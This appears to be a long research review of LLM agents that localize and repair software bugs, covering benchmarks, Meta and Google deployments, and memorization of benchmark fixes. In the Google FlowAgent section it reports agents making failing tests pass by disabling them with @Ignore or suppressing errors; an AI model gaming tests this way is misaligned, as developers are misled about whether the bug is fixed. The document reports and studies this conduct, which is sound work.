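GPT-6 Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at finding the right files and only slightly better at finding the right blocks of code, but it was more precise and used about a quarter as many tokens. More elaborate scaffolds did not help agents find more of the right blocks. GPT-5.2-Codex found 59.5 percent of them with mini-SWE-agent and 49.9 percent with OpenAI's Codex CLI. With Codex CLI it named fewer blocks, but a larger share of them were right.

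The content of the report made a much larger difference. When the report had no error trace but named the faulty method, Astra covered 94.8 percent of the blocks. On the 42 bugs whose reports had no trace and named neither the method nor its file, it covered 65.6 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 82.8 to 44.9 percent on the same two groups. GPT-5.2-Codex did worst, at 14.3 percent, when the error trace pointed to the wrong component, but there were only seven such bugs, too few to say much.

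So the knowledge agents lack is mostly where the fault is, and Jiang and colleagues trace the failures to how agents look for it. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use to coordinate, a log file contained the error that explained the failure. Successful and failed runs both opened this log early. The successful runs searched it for "Exception", while the failed ones went to particular lines or searched for messages about how the servers elect a leader, and found unrelated errors. Another ZooKeeper report repeatedly mentioned the quorum, the group of servers that must agree on a change. Agents therefore searched the `quorum` folder, although the faulty file was one folder up, and built a coherent but wrong explanation from what they found.

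Agents rarely recovered from a bad start. Jiang and colleagues analysed 124 runs and found only 26 in which the agent's final answer lay outside the first two source files it had opened. Nine of those 26 were among the 80 successful runs. This is partly to be expected, since an agent whose first guess is right has no reason to move on. But it also means that open-ended agents use their freedom to go back less than one might hope, and so end up with nearly the same weakness as a fixed pipeline.

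The agents also knew too little about how the system behaves when it runs. A failure that depends on the timing of several machines is hard to reproduce, so an agent often has no test that could show its explanation is wrong. Even when an agent could run the code, it sometimes gave up because it tried to recreate the entire incident instead of testing one small part.

Of 20 GPT-5.4 answers that covered none of the right code blocks, four correctly described the bug's mechanism but placed the fault at a different point in it, and the other 16 were wrong or incomplete. In a small trial with six bugs, a repair agent edited the right block in 50 percent of attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 11 percent when it had none, and 0 percent when it had a bad one.

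### Bugs that need several edits

When a fix has several pieces, finding the code is only part of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) studied how a fix's shape affects the repair of C++ programs from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Most other difficulties are absent in these programs because there is no repository to search and the contest problem defines the right answer. They paired each wrong submission with a correct one by the same person and kept the 640 pairs whose fix was at most five lines long.

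The table covers ChatRepair and a newer tool, CodeCorrector, each run with three cheap models. Each combination of tool and model had up to ten rounds per bug, and the prompt marked the faulty lines. The table counts a bug as repaired if any combination produced a program that passed the tests.

| Shape of the fix | Bugs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 251 | 78.5% |
| Several lines in one place | 226 | 50.0% |
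| Single lines in several places | 67 | 58.2% |
| Several places, at least one with several lines | 96 | 50.0% |

Among fixes longer than one line, spreading the changes over several places made little difference to the success rate. The variety of edits mattered more. Liu and colleagues sorted the same bugs by whether the fix inserts, deletes, renames or moves code. Agents succeeded 75.2 percent of the time when the fix used only one of these operations, and 38.6 percent of the time when it used all four.

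With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best cheap model, ChatRepair fixed 292 bugs when the exact lines were marked, 237 when only the surrounding region was marked, and 205 when nothing was marked. CodeCorrector fixed 295, 179 and 112, so it matched ChatRepair when given the exact lines but fixed far fewer bugs without any location. Removing the location multiplied the odds of repair (repaired bugs divided by unrepaired ones) by 0.32 for one-line bugs and by 0.56 for bugs with all four operations, though the smaller drop could be chance. Knowing which line is wrong nearly solves a one-line bug, but a model still needs to understand how the program works to fix a complicated one.

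Stronger models did much better. Liu and colleagues excluded the easiest bugs, those with all four operations, and any that most of the cheap combinations had fixed. They gave each model ten ordinary rounds with ChatRepair on the remaining 211 bugs, then three rounds with high reasoning on those still unsolved. The costs are calculated from the attempts per dollar they report.

| Model | Fixed in ordinary rounds | Added by high reasoning | Total of 211 | Cost per fixed bug |
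|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 175 | 3 | 178 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 90 | 81 | 171 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 64 | 139 | $0.03 |

GPT-5 seems to have been reasoning throughout the study by Liu and colleagues, so their conclusion that reasoning helps it very little is probably a misreading. GPT-5 wrote about 10,000 tokens per attempt (7.7 million over 772 attempts), while Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning mode, wrote fewer than 1,000. It is better to compare the totals, which put DeepSeek-V4-pro close behind GPT-5. Liu and colleagues also recommend trying the cheap model first and sending only its failures to the expensive one, which the last column supports.

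An 84 percent success rate on the harder bugs suggests that models have little trouble with fixes made of several small pieces when the program is short, the faulty lines are marked and the goal is clear. Real repositories lack all three conditions. Scale Labs found that scores on SWE-bench Pro dropped as the reference solution touched more files and added more lines. SWE-bench Verified has too few fixes that touch three or more files to show this effect well. But the finding dates from 2025, when the best model solved 23 percent of the tasks, and the decline may be less steep now.

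### Other languages and private code

The same 2025 results are the main evidence on how agents perform across programming languages. Some models solved more than 30 percent of the Go and Python tasks, while rates on JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30 percent, depending on the model. All four languages are among the most widely used, so these results provide little evidence about rare ones. Meta's 123 test failures cover 15 languages, but Maddila and colleagues give no results by language.

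The particular project mattered at least as much. In some repositories, no model solved more than 10 percent of the tasks, while in others some models solved over half. Scale Labs also tested models on 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7 percent on the public tasks to 17.8 on the private ones, and GPT-5 from 23.1 to 14.9. The private tasks may be harder, but models also cannot have learned these projects' conventions and internal functions in pretraining, and the failing agents in *Know Before Fix* mostly lacked that kind of knowledge.

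### Repair inside Meta and Google

Companies have the private code and the people who know what it is for. The largest published deployments, at Meta and Google, start from a failing test instead of a written issue, which gives the agent an error message and a way to check its fix. Maddila and colleagues cite an earlier Google agent, Passerine, that was three times as likely to fix bugs reported by machines as other bugs. Acceptance rates from the Meta and Google systems are therefore probably higher than they would be for users' bug reports.

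Meta's agent works on tests that break in code the company has already merged. A bot collects the error, tries to identify the change that caused it and opens a task. The agent then uses 15 tools to search, read, edit and test. Once the failing test passes, a language model judges whether an engineer would accept the patch, the wider test suite runs, and a person reviews the result.

The judge was a weak filter. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found only 57 acceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones. This filtering raised the share of acceptable patches from 23 percent to 29 percent.

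Between February and April 2025 the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 25.5 percent of all the fixes and 31.5 percent of those reviewed. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 were about tests that somebody had already fixed or that were unreliable, which was the most common theme. Another 19 described fixes that were partly right and useful as a starting point. In 11, engineers objected that the agent didn't understand the production system. For instance, it had tried to remove a setting that a running program still used.

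Google's FlowAgent, described in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026), runs when a developer's change fails its tests before being merged. It has to be quick, because half of developers make their next edit within 27 minutes of the failure. FlowAgent uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further on its own code, and it stops after 30 minutes or 100 tool calls. Its median time to a successful fix was just under 10 minutes.

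Before FlowAgent's launch, three experienced developers examined its fixes for 195 test failures from 37 teams and judged 131 of them (67 percent) correct. It has run across the whole company since October 2025.

| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent tried to fix them | 781,874 | 30% |
| It produced a fix that passed | 421,818 | 54% |
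| It posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% |
| The developer opened the fix | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

FlowAgent skips unreliable tests, changes made by automated tools, and changes of more than 100 files or 1,000 lines, so the figures cover the easier cases. It also discards a fix if the developer has edited or merged the change in the meantime.

Developers applied just under 10 percent of the posted fixes, far below both the 67 percent from the manual check and Meta's 25.5 percent. Most of the shortfall comes from fixes that nobody opened, so it doesn't measure their quality. At Meta, a fix arrives as a change for review, and the broken test stays on the team's list until somebody deals with it. At Google, the author of the change is already working on the problem and can ignore a suggestion without consequence. The count also leaves out Google developers who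 read the fix and typed it in themselves. The manual check is limited because the three reviewers didn't own the code. Both systems ran on models that are now well behind the best.

Some of the rejected fixes failed in ways that better localization would not have prevented. Some of FlowAgent's patches made a test pass by disabling it with `@Ignore`, or by wrapping the failing check in code that suppresses the error. Others undid the change that the developer was trying to make. In one patch, the test required more than two messages when it should have required exactly three. At Meta, reviewers complained that the agent had changed the program when the mistake was in the test. When a test fails, choosing whether to change the code or the test requires knowing what the developer intended.

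Meta now flags patches that closely reverse the change that broke the test, and Google is adding a step to catch fixes that remove tests or revert the developer's work. These checks can block known ways of evading a bug, but they could not have helped the Google developer who rejected a fix because "I didn't want to sort the list".

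## How much of the success is memory of the benchmark?

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and developers had published every fix before the benchmark existed. An agent that solves one may have worked out the fix or seen it during training. It may also know a project such as Django well enough to go straight to the right file without having memorized the fix. These three cases differ in how much they help someone with a new bug, and researchers test for them in different ways.

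| What the model knows | How researchers test for it | Useful for a new bug in the same project? | Useful for private code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published fix | give it a few words of the issue, or only the problem's number, and see if it writes the patch | no | no |
| The project's names and layout | ask for the faulty file without showing any code, or rename everything | yes | no |
| How bugs of that kind work | use problems newer than its training data, or rewrite the code without changing what it does | yes | yes |

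The tests for memorization are imperfect. A model can write an obvious fix from a few words without having seen it. A model that fails on rewritten code may have relied on memorizing the original, or the rewritten code may be harder to read.

### Reciting the fix

OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which found the flawed tests, also looked for memorized fixes. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It had each problem's number, issue, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns in which to vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model graded how much information the answer contained that the prompt had not. Another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published cases.

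All three models reproduced details of the fix or the issue for some problems, but OpenAI doesn't give a count. The published examples also prove different things.

The clearest example is Gemini's response on the Django username bug. The prompt contained the problem's number, `django__django-11099`, and a request for the issue text and the patch. Gemini got the issue's title slightly wrong, but it wrote the corrected pattern for both classes, with the right file and line numbers. It could not have worked out the line numbers just from knowing how `$` works in Python.

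GPT-5.2 was given a problem number and part of a sentence, which mentioned a database query "when username is None". It named the right file and function and wrote the condition `if username is None or password is None`, exactly as the developers had, though the hint didn't mention passwords. When nothing arrives under the name `username`, Django's method looks for the value under the project's own name for that field, such as `email`. The developers put their check after this step, but GPT-5.2 put it before, so its patch would have rejected every user who logs in that way. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model had remembered the condition without its correct position.

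Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they were part of Astropy's public code before the fix. This shows that Opus had memorized some of Astropy, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had memorized the fix.

Knowledge of a project can also help a model pass tests that it should fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who had read Django's release notes could have known this too.

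*Schrödinger's Code Repository* tried to measure how often models recall benchmark problems. People split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and showed them to a model one at a time. After each piece, they judged whether the model had produced details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65 percent of the problems, and recalled the patch or its tests on more than 18 percent (at least 90 problems). The larger figure includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model could know from the project. The paper doesn't describe testing the procedure on problems the models could not have seen, so it is unclear how often a good guess would have been counted as recall.

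Another approach is to check whether a model's finished code copies the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build whole programs from a specification, each modelled on a public project, and measures the share of 12-token runs in the agent's code that also appear in the original. An exact copy of a 100-token file has 89 such runs, and changing one token in the middle alters 12 of them, which lowers the share from 100 to 87 percent. A high share therefore requires long stretches of identical code.

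| Model | Tasks (of 186) with over 50% copied | Tasks with over 75% copied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 |

Other checks found less evidence of memorization. Scale Labs compared agents' patches with the developers' on its refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganize code without changing what it does, and found much less overlap than copying would produce. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch. Low overlap rules out copying, but a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently.

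### Knowing where things are

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested whether models knew a project's layout by giving them only the text of an issue and asking which file contained the bug. Several strong models were often right. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which summarizes the study, performance dropped on issues from outside SWE-bench.

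*Schrödinger's Code Repository* takes the opposite approach and removes the familiar landmarks. It changes each SWE-bench Verified problem at four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the issue. One model rewrites it, another checks that nothing essential is missing, and a person reviews the result.
- Level 2 replaces the project's own names for folders, files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` in other names too. The names of Python's own functions and of outside libraries stay the same.
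- Level 3 shuffles the order of functions and methods within a file.
- Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

At level 2 the files on disk don't change. A translator converts what the agent reads into the new names and its commands back into the old ones. Levels 3 and 4 change only the files that the gold patch touches. The researchers kept a changed version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests that exposed the bug still failed. They made three versions of every problem and averaged the results. The agent was mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 250 actions.

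| Version of the problems | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1, issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2, names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Level 3, functions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Level 4, nearby code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |
| Actions per problem, original | 20.5 | 11.3 | 46.2 |
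| Actions per problem, all four levels | 33.1 | 19.8 | 99.8 |

The success rate of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7 to 42.3 percent. This 14.4-point drop was the largest, but the researchers ran the model only on the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of recall. On the full benchmark, the other three models' rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points, a loss of 8 to 24 percent of their successes.

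Renaming alone accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop and nearly all of GPT-5.1's. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on memory of its exact text.

The agents spent most of their additional actions (81.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6 percent for DeepSeek) moving through folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments, and the rest editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek also ran a lot of code to see what it did. DeepSeek used far more actions in every setting and kept more of its score, so exploration can apparently make up for some of the missing familiarity.

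One Django problem shows how this works. When a field has a fixed list of choices, Django automatically adds a method that returns the readable label of the current choice. For a field called `foo`, the method is `get_foo_display`. The issue reports that Django overwrites a programmer's own method of the same name. The table shows what the agent had to find.

| | Original project | Renamed project |
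|---|---|---|
| Folder | `django/db/models/` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/` |
| File with the bug | `fields/__init__.py` | `entries/__init__.py` |
| Pattern for the method's name | `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

In the original project, the agent listed the top folder and searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/`. The search returned two files, and the first contained the line that installs the automatic method without checking whether one exists. After a short look at the second file, the agent identified adding that check as the fix. The run took 37 actions.

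In the renamed project, the agent listed the Python files, looked through the top-level folders, and searched the source code and tests before it opened the right file. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration, and prepared a small reproduction of the bug to confirm that it had found the right place. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions. The agent could already produce the fix, and needed the other 180 actions to find the location and confirm it.

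Strange names could make repair harder for an agent even in a project it had never seen, so separating that effect from memory requires problems the agent could not have memorized. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 110 problems from the March 2026 round of SWE-rebench, all newer than the model, and solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the four changes.

This support is weaker than it looks, because the model would have solved 14 or 15 problems instead of 19 if it had lost the same share of its successes as on the old benchmark, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The number of actions is more informative. The changes lengthened GPT-5.4-mini's runs by 76 percent on the old problems and by 8 percent on the new ones, so odd names alone seem to add few actions. But the new problems were also much harder for it, and an agent that is going to fail may stop after about the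 same number of actions whatever the names are.

The advantage also extends to projects outside the benchmark. On 144 questions about Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, three projects that SWE-bench doesn't use, the changes lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100. DeepSeek's score fell only slightly, from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43 percent more actions.

### Rewritten versions of Defects4J

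Defects4J dates from 2014, so models have had much longer to absorb it than newer benchmarks. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, looked for signs of memorization in open models. They found 80 percent of Defects4J's projects in The Stack, a public code collection that many model developers use for pretraining. They also measured surprisal on the corrected files, and 5-gram accuracy, which is how often a model, given the preceding code, produces the next five tokens exactly.

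| Model | 5-gram accuracy on Defects4J | On Java projects from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 6 billion parameters | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 64% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 51% | 41% |

The last column shows how much code a model can predict without having seen it, because much code is routine. CodeGen scored far above that level. Given the first 11 lines of an extract from one Defects4J fix, it reproduced the next 12, including the programmer's comment "assume 3 matches". Llama 3.1, which had about 15 times as much training text, showed much weaker signs of memorization. The metric can understate memory, because a line break in a different place counts as a miss. It can also overstate memory of the fix, because the buggy and corrected versions of a file are nearly identical.

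CodeGen also scored 65 percent on files from SWE-bench, compared with 42 percent on new Python projects, although its training data ends before SWE-bench came out. It had learned the projects SWE-bench draws on, and some of the fixes date back to 2017.

These measurements show that a model has seen the code, but not that seeing it helps with repair. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by rewriting code with bugs that lie within one function and asking seven models to repair both versions. They replaced names with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped the two sides of comparisons, and made other changes, using only those that people had rated as natural. They prompted each model ten times per version and counted a prompt as successful if any patch in the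 answer passed the tests.

They used GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023, for comparison. The table shows the average success rate on bugs that a model fixed at least once in the original code.

| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
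| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

All seven models did worse on rewritten Defects4J bugs, by 4.0 to 16.0 points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell the most, from 35.1 to 19.1 percent. On GitBug-Java, Claude and GPT-4o lost nothing on average, which fits the idea that they partly remember Defects4J. But the GitBug-Java comparison uses only 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o. The models' training data also ends at about the time the last GitBug-Java bugs appeared, so they could have seen some of the fixes.

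Luck may explain part of the weaker models' fall, as in the retests by Haroon and colleagues, because De Koning and colleagues also kept only bugs that a model had already fixed at least once. A model with a 10 percent chance of fixing each bug would average about 15 percent on the bugs it fixed at least once in ten tries, but 10 percent when retested on those same bugs. Luck may explain most of StarCoder2's fall from 13.9 to 6.1 percent. The effect is small for a model such as Claude, which fixes most of its bugs nearly every time.

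The link with familiarity is better evidence of memorization. De Koning and colleagues could calculate surprisal for the four open models, and performance fell most on rewritten versions of the files with the lowest surprisal, which were the most familiar. Three of the four models also did worse on rewritten versions of the least familiar files, probably because they were already unsure how to fix those bugs.

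Renaming alone rarely hurt in this experiment. Claude and GPT-4o were more sensitive to replacing a chain of `else if` conditions with nested ones. The results probably differ from those of *Schrödinger's Code Repository* because De Koning and colleagues gave the model the faulty function, and names matter most when the model has to find it.

Rewriting programs can also greatly reduce repair success where memory is an unlikely cause. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) started from 164 short Java programs with hand-planted bugs, chosen because models were less likely to have seen them. It applied eight kinds of rewriting to produce 1,450 new versions, and tested five older models that other researchers had trained on bug fixes. Renaming one local variable per program cut the share of bugs fixed by 50.5 to 57.3 percent. Renaming the method lowered it by 3 to 8 percent, and renaming a parameter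 made little difference either way.

The real fall after renaming a variable was probably slightly larger. The published rates for the 100 programs in that test match whole numbers of bugs only if the researchers divided by the total plus the number fixed. For example, 14.53 percent is 17/117. On that reading, the models fixed 17 to 33 bugs before the renaming and 7 to 14 after it, a drop of 58 to 63 percent. These are small models from before the current generation, and a fall this steep says more about how fragile they were than about memory. It is a warning against treating every drop on rewritten code as proof of contamination. (Rewriting hardly affected the newest models on the short LeetCode programs discussed earlier.)

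### Removing the fixes a model could have seen

Researchers can also discard problems that may have been in a model's training data instead of changing them. Companies rarely publish that data, so *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage process to infer what it probably contained.

The first stage asks whether the model trained on the project at all. It finds pieces of code that recur within the project, cuts each one off just before a word that is rare elsewhere, and has the model continue. Getting the word exactly right is a hit. If a model that had never seen the project would get a hit with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n attempts is

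p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of a lucky hit (P₀ = 0.1), six or more hits in 20 attempts would happen about 1.1 percent of the time, so the model has probably seen the project.

The second stage takes the project's code from the model's training cutoff and checks whether the fix is still in it by comparing the code or, if that is inconclusive, running the tests. The method's AUC was about 0.9 on three open models with public training data.

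Wu and colleagues applied the method to published SWE-bench Verified results. The middle columns below come from their counts of solved problems.

| Model | Solved, fix probably in training data | Solved, fix probably absent | Fall in score after removing the suspicious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 25.8% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.0% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | 67.3% | 53.9% | 14.7% |
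| Claude 4 (2025) | 80.4% | 70.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.3% |

The last column is relative to the model's original score. GPT-4 was twice as likely to solve a problem if it had probably seen the fix, while the newer models had a much smaller advantage. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed had the smallest fall, 5.2 percent.

Memory may not explain the whole gap. The first stage found every project in every closed model's training data, so the sorting depends entirely on the second stage, which never queries the model. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so a fix is usually "absent" because developers later removed or rewrote it. Bugs in code that keeps changing may be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to memory. Some of the absent fixes may also have been in the training data, through older copies of the project or discussions of the issue, in which case the gap understates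 the effect of memory.

Wu and colleagues also report that the ten best systems all lost more than 20 percent on problems that would take a person one to four hours. But only 21 to 25 such problems remained after the filtering. GPT-5 with OpenHands solved 14 of 42 before filtering and 5 of 21 after, and two more solutions would have erased the difference.

Having seen a fix often didn't help. All ten systems failed on 30 problems whose fixes were probably in their training data, and in 16 of these they edited the wrong place. The fix for one Django bug was a single line in the function that returns a time zone's name, but Doubao-Seed changed a function in the code for PostgreSQL databases.

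The issue text can also give away the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites an analysis of 251 patches by an early GPT-4 agent, which found that the issue contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. All ten systems solved 61 problems whose fixes were probably absent from their training data, and 21 of those issues contained hints about the solution. An agent that follows such a hint isn't relying on memory, but its score still overstates how well it would do with an ordinary bug report.

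### What familiarity is worth

Ramos and colleagues point out that familiarity with a project is not a problem in itself. A programmer who uses Django every day knows where the field code is and what changed in version 4.1. Someone who wants help with Django benefits when a model has the same knowledge, so for that person the original SWE-bench scores are more realistic than the scores on renamed code.

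That defence doesn't cover memorized fixes, because a new bug in Django has no published fix to remember. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects on repair. Renaming removes familiar names, but a model may still recognize the bug and recall how the developers fixed it. The strongest models are also missing from these tests. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* used mostly small, cheap models, and Ramos and colleagues found that larger models reproduce more of their training data. Claude Fable 5, which has the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, also copied the most in *E2E-SWE*. According to Scale Labs, Anthropic screens its SWE-bench results for signs of memorization and leaves the flagged problems out of its headline scores, a practice it described for Claude Opus 4.7.

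### What to expect on private code

A company's private code is much like a renamed project, because the model has learned the programming language and the public libraries but not the company's own names. Epoch AI warns that SWE-bench Verified results might not carry over to such code. The loss could be similar to that in the renaming experiments, which found 8 to 24 percent fewer solved problems, about 1.6 to 2.2 times as many actions, and 2.6 to 3.6 times as much text to read.

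Real private code could be easier than this, because engineers choose names that describe what things do, while `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database results. It could also be harder. On Scale Labs' private tasks, Claude Opus 4.1's relative loss was within this range, but GPT-5's was larger. Wu and colleagues also found that when completing code, models predicted the exact text up to 60 percent more often in projects they had seen.

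Much of the work is exploration, so limits on the length of a run matter more for private code. Scale Labs capped some runs at 50 turns. At one action per turn, the agent that needed 37 actions for the Django bug would have finished under that cap, but the one that needed 217 would have run out of turns before writing the correct patch.

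## Can models find bugs that nobody has reported?

A bug report gives an agent some idea of where to look and shows that somebody considers the program's behaviour wrong. An agent searching for unreported bugs has neither clue, so it has to work out what the program is supposed to do before it can call anything a bug.

One such bug was in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `ScalarFormatter` class accepts either a number, which sets an offset for the numbers on an axis, or `True` or `False`, which turns the feature on or off. To detect `True` or `False`, the code checked whether the value was in the list `[True, False]`. In Python, 1 equals `True`, so an offset of 1 passed the check and turned the feature on instead of setting the offset to 1. The code is valid and doesn't crash. To see the bug, a reader has to know that 1 equals `True` and realize that somebody might want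 an offset of exactly 1.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 open-source projects in 22 programming languages and asked agents to find and fix them without bug reports. The best agent fixed 4.7 percent.

### Evidence of what a program should do

A test like this is fair only if the repository shows what the right behaviour is. Lieret and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether about 9,000 candidate bugs met this condition, and dropped the 40 percent that the three models did not all accept. One rejected change made gson, a Java library for JSON data, convert text into a number where it had previously raised an error. Nothing in gson specified such a conversion, so the old behaviour was as defensible as the new one.

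For the bugs they kept, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol searched each repository for evidence of the intended behaviour. Most bugs had several kinds.

| Evidence | Share of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing test | 88.1% | A SciPy test already gave the right result for data with missing values, which a typo in the code broke |
| A rule the code must keep | 82.4% | In Jest, saving a record as JSON and loading it again should return the same record |
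| A comment documenting a function | 57.9% | A pandas function should take its time step from its first argument, but ignored part of it |
| Similar code elsewhere | 39.3% | Two dask functions replaced a missing data type with a default, while a third crashed |
| A name | 28.4% | A variable called `last_option` in click could end up holding an earlier option |
| An outside standard | 11.1% | Luxon rejected a time zone that the standard for email dates allows |

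The agent found such evidence for all but two of the 4,025 bugs with a valid result. But it had the hidden tests for each bug, so it knew which behaviour to look up. The experiment shows that a reader who suspects a particular bug can usually confirm it from the repository. An agent without the tests first has to work out which behaviour to suspect, in projects that average 292,000 lines of code.

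### Finding and fixing everything at once

The bugs come from reported issues for which developers merged fixes. For each fix, Lieret and colleagues looked up when somebody had last changed the lines it touches, to estimate when the bug was introduced. They picked the version of each project that contained the most of these bugs. In those versions, the faulty lines had been unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the developers' fix came another 293 days later.

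The agent gets the project at that version, without its history or an internet connection, and is told to fix every bug it can find. Hidden tests for each bug determine the score, as on SWE-bench. The agents ran on mini-SWE-agent, with limits of 1,000 steps and 12 hours per project. The table shows five models at their highest tested reasoning settings.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Average cost per project |
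|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7% | $72.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | $2.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.5% | $3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.3% | $53.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.6% | $24.51 |

Sol fixed 13.4 percent of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines and 1.2 percent in those with more than 500,000. In five small date and time libraries, it fixed 25 to 56 percent. General knowledge of calendars may partly make up for not knowing the project, although each of these libraries has only a handful of bugs in the benchmark. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, would probably score higher.

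The scores also depend on how readily a model edits code. Language models that reviewed the final patches counted roughly 4,000 attempted bug fixes by Sol and 390 by Opus. Sol's score corresponds to about 190 fixed bugs and Opus's to about 50, so roughly one in twenty of Sol's attempts and one in seven of Opus's fixed a bug in the benchmark. Some of the other attempts may have fixed real bugs that the benchmark doesn't contain. Opus read more files than Sol but changed far less code, possibly because the prompt forbade edits outside the task and threatened a score of zero for breaking an old test.

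In the runs Lieret and colleagues analysed, none of the four models came close to the limits. The longest run took 648 steps and 5.5 hours, and every run ended because the agent declared itself finished. In the median Sol run, the agent had read 6.9 percent of the project's files.

### Why a description helps more than the exact line

Lieret and colleagues repeated the test on 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, and gave the agents different kinds of help.

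| Help given | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact line ranges to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Exact line ranges, one run per bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Giving Sol the exact line ranges of the developers' fixes raised its score fourfold, and giving it the issue texts raised the score almost sixteenfold. Lieret and colleagues' results suggest that localizing bugs matters less than recognizing them, although they conclude that finding and localizing the bugs is the hard part. When Sol had a separate run for each bug and the exact lines to change, it still failed on 61 percent of the bugs. Adding the issue text cut the failures to 13 percent.

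A line range doesn't show what is wrong. An agent sent to the matplotlib check would find a valid test for two values, but it would still have to think of the number 1 as a case. The issue includes that case. It also lets the agent write a script that fails before the fix and passes after it, so it can tell when it has finished. Once Sol had the issue texts, the line ranges added only 3 points, because a description usually contains enough names to search for.

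This also helps explain why models found nearly every planted bug in the short LeetCode programs, where the problem statement defined the right output. In a repository, information about the right output is spread over tests, comments and similar functions, and the agent has to work out which piece applies to which line.

Issue texts may help partly because some contain the solution. Others may state a detail that the hidden tests check but the repository doesn't specify. In a stricter review, a model found full support in the repository for everything the hidden tests expected in 87.6 percent of cases, so a few bugs may be unfair without a report, but far too few to account for the gap.

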